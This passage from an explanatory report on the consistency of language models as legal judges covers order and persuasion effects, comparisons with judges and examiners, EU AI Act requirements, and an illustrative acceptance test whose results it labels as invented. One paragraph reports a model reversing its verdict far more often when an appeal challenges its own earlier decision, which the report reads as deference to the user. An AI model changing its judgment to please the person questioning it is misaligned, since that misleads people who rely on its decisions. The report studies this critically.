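| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,192 or 1,024 tokens | 60.3% | 62.8% | 18.1% | 16.4% |
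| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro for order) | 8,192 or 1,024 tokens | 61.0% | 60.8% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | Medium or low effort | 60.8% | 62.2% | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | On or off | 68.5% | 68.5% | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | On or off | 69.5% | 65.2% | 25.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On or off | 67.0% | 62.5% | 21.6% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On or off | 70.1% | 64.5% | 27.2% | 26.1% |
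| GPT-5-nano | Medium or minimal effort | 63.5% | 58.9% | 31.0% | 57.8% |
| Magistral and Mistral Small | Different models | 60.9% | 61.7% | 37.9% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | On or off | 61.8% | 62.4% | 31.0% | 28.4% |

More reasoning did not reliably make verdicts less sensitive to order or to persuasion. In seven of the ten pairs of settings, the verdict changed with the order more often under the setting with more reasoning, though most of these gaps are small enough to be chance. Only one difference in persuadability between paired settings was statistically significant, and it came from a version of the test in which the advocates had seen the arguments from the real case.

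A low persuadability score can also be a bad sign. GPT-5-nano at minimal effort had the lowest score in the table, but its verdict changed in 58% of trials when the order was changed, about the rate expected from random choice. It apparently couldn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

Suttle and Lillis conclude that the effect of order exceeds ordinary instability in almost all cases. Their baseline was how often each model gave its most common answer when it saw no arguments, which has to be converted to a flip rate before the two can be compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer 92% of the time at the larger budget, which corresponds to a flip rate between 8% and 15%, so its 11.2% flip rate when the order changed could be noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share was 97%, which corresponds to a flip rate of at most 6%, so its 18.1% probably does reflect the order. Repeating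 the same arguments in the same order would have settled this by showing how often answers flip when the order stays the same.

In another of their tests, the models first decided a case from the facts alone and then read an argument for the losing side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger budget changed its verdict 11% of the time when the argument came in a fresh prompt, and 55% of the time when it came as a reply to the model's own earlier decision. An appeal in the same conversation could therefore succeed because the model defers to the user, regardless of the appeal's merits.

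### Comparing models with judges and examiners

In some experiments, models follow the law much more uniformly than judges do. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. A passenger who was badly hurt in an accident sues the friend who was driving. Her losses beyond medical bills and wages come to $750,000, but Kansas limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska doesn't. The judge must decide which state's law applies. The case's eight versions varied the legal test, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic.

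The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, while GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs (25 per version). Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and only older, non-reasoning models did slightly worse than the judges. The judges departed from the law systematically, applying the Kansas limit in 31% of cases when the law required it in 46%, perhaps because they thought the limit unfair to a disfigured victim.

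Half of the versions used a flexible standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment treats the state where both people live as the only correct answer. Posner and Saran doubt that only one answer is correct, because a standard gives judges some discretion. GPT-5's perfect score on those versions may therefore mean that it consistently chose one of several defensible readings.

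In an earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 31 federal judges and 91 law students on a war crimes appeal, varying which side the precedent favoured and whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in every run, compared with 91% of students and 40% of judges. GPT-4o read summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out some details that made the defendant sympathetic.

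Deciding like a student made GPT-4o a worse judge than the professionals, as Posner and Saran suggest, only if the professionals were right to let remorse affect a question of guilt. In further runs, mostly with newer models, 12 of 14 set-ups were closer to the students than to the judges. Both exceptions used GPT-4.1, which should worry a tester because it tended to follow the precedent at a temperature of 1.0 and go against it at 0.7.

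In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 Thai bar examination answers, using the same grading rules and reference answers. A panel of three leading models agreed with one another more than the examiners did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 compared with 0.36.

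Nearly all of the gap came from three answers to one question. The candidates had reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules don't cover that case. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. On the other 12 answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. Of the 26 models, 22 graded the disputed answers about as the two lenient examiners did, and none matched the strict one. High agreement between models may therefore mean that a defensible minority view has disappeared. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one examiner and three answers.

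### Does human inconsistency excuse the model's?

Human inconsistency matters because the agency has to choose between its officials and a model. If the officials disagree on 20% of couriers and the model changes its answer on 5%, rejecting the model for its instability would leave couriers with a less predictable system.

The results from 61 judges and 200 runs of GPT-5 are not directly comparable, though, because the runs are more like one judge deciding the same case 200 times. The human equivalent of a flip rate is how often an official decides a case differently the second time, after forgetting it. Disagreement between officials corresponds to disagreement between models, which can be almost total, as in the contract experiment.

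A model's inconsistency can follow a pattern, since eight of Suttle and Lillis's 20 judge configurations significantly favoured the first or second party. The National Law Review article is therefore only partly right to argue that human inconsistency follows identifiable patterns, such as fatigue or political views, while a model's is random noise. Random variation is also easier to reduce by repeating the question than a shared bias is.

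Human inconsistency is a weaker excuse for a model's inconsistency when one model decides every case. A courier who loses before one official can appeal to another who may see the case differently, but a second run of the same model has the same weaknesses. People can also privately test a model thousands of times to find the wording that wins, which they can't do with an official. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, partly because their results may not be consistent and reproducible enough. In the courier's case, it is reasonable to require that the model make no more errors than the officials, that it be at least as stable, and that a person hear any appeal.

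### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". High-risk uses include helping courts apply the law to facts and making decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, so a tool that classifies couriers could well count as high-risk.

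The article sets no maximum flip rate. On a narrow reading, a system whose accuracy stays at 90% performs consistently even if different couriers get the wrong label on each run. The requirement about inconsistencies supports a stricter reading.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as these. Anyone planning to deploy a system should check the Act's current text for the date.

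### An acceptance test for the courier model

The agency first fixes the model version, prompt, reasoning effort, written convention and referral rule. In this example, the convention is to treat evenly balanced cases as employment, and the referral rule is to accept a label if five runs agree and otherwise send the case to an official. The test measures the system's final decisions, because those are what affect couriers.

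Next, the agency sets its limits before anyone sees a result. At the earlier costs of $500 for a wrong label and $20 for a review, the break-even error rate is 4%. The agency chooses a stricter limit of 2% for decisions that reverse because of wording or order. Even at 2%, 400 couriers a year could have good reason to feel cheated, and the $500 doesn't include the damage to trust. These limits are value judgements, so a named official should approve them.

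A panel of employment lawyers then chooses the cases without seeing the model's answers:

- 200 clear cases, on which at least nine in ten lawyers agree.
- 100 ambiguous cases, on which the panel splits no more unevenly than 6 to 4.
- 60 cases with a decisive fact removed.
- 60 pairs of cases in which one courier has a strictly stronger claim to be an employee.

Each clear and ambiguous case goes through the system five times: twice unchanged, once faithfully reworded, once with the courier's and company's statements in the opposite order, and once with a more polished statement that adds no facts. A reversal means the system accepts "employee" for one version and "contractor" for another. The results below are invented.

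| Test | Most failures allowed | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on a clear case | 3 of 200 | 7 | 2 |
| "Contractor" without review on an ambiguous case | 1 of 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Reversal when nothing changes | 1 of 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversal after rewording | 1 of 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversal after swapping the statements | 1 of 300 | 1 | 6 |
| Reversal after polishing a statement | 1 of 300 | 1 | 0 |
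| Stronger claim gets "contractor", weaker gets "employee" | 0 of 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Any label without review when a decisive fact is missing | 0 of 60 | 5 | 0 |

The allowed counts are low because a small test could miss a higher true rate. Three errors in 200 cases give 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 4%, and one reversal in 300 gives the same confidence that the true reversal rate is below 2%. Zero failures in 60 shows only that the rate is below about 5%. The first row requires 200 clear cases that the system accepts, so if some go to an official, the agency adds more cases to reach 200.

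A reversal requires five matching runs in each order, so chance alone should almost never cause one. Even if the model is equally likely to give either label, the probability is $2 \times (1/32)^2$, or about 0.2%. The six reversals after swapping the statements therefore suggest that order affects the model's answers.

Neither setting passes. Reasoning reduces errors on clear cases but makes the system more sensitive to order, a trade-off similar to the one in the clinical coding study. The agency shouldn't relax the limit after seeing the result. It could run each case in both orders, refer any case whose labels differ, and repeat the test on new cases, since the old ones influenced the fix. If reasoning can't be turned off, the agency can compare the model's lowest and highest effort settings instead.

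A system that referred every case to officials would pass every row, so the agency should also run 200 random cases from its real workload and check that its officials could handle the share that the system refers. The whole test takes about 9,400 runs per reasoning setting.

Someone also needs to read the errors. If the model gave both wrong labels with reasoning on because it treated a compulsory uniform as mere branding, every courier who has to wear a uniform is at risk of being mislabelled, even though two errors are within the limit. The agency should fix a shared cause like this before launch, then keep sending officials a random sample of accepted cases to find other shared causes.

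Once the system is running, using a form to collect the same facts from every courier will reduce the advantage of a well-told story. The agency should store each decision and reopen it only for a new fact or an appeal. Appeals should go to an official who hasn't seen the model's label.

The agency must repeat the full test after every model update and after any change to the prompt, the reasoning effort or the legal standard. It should keep some cases unused for these repeat tests. Running 30 fixed cases every week can also help detect an update that the provider didn't announce. Until a new version passes, the agency should keep using the old one or have officials decide.
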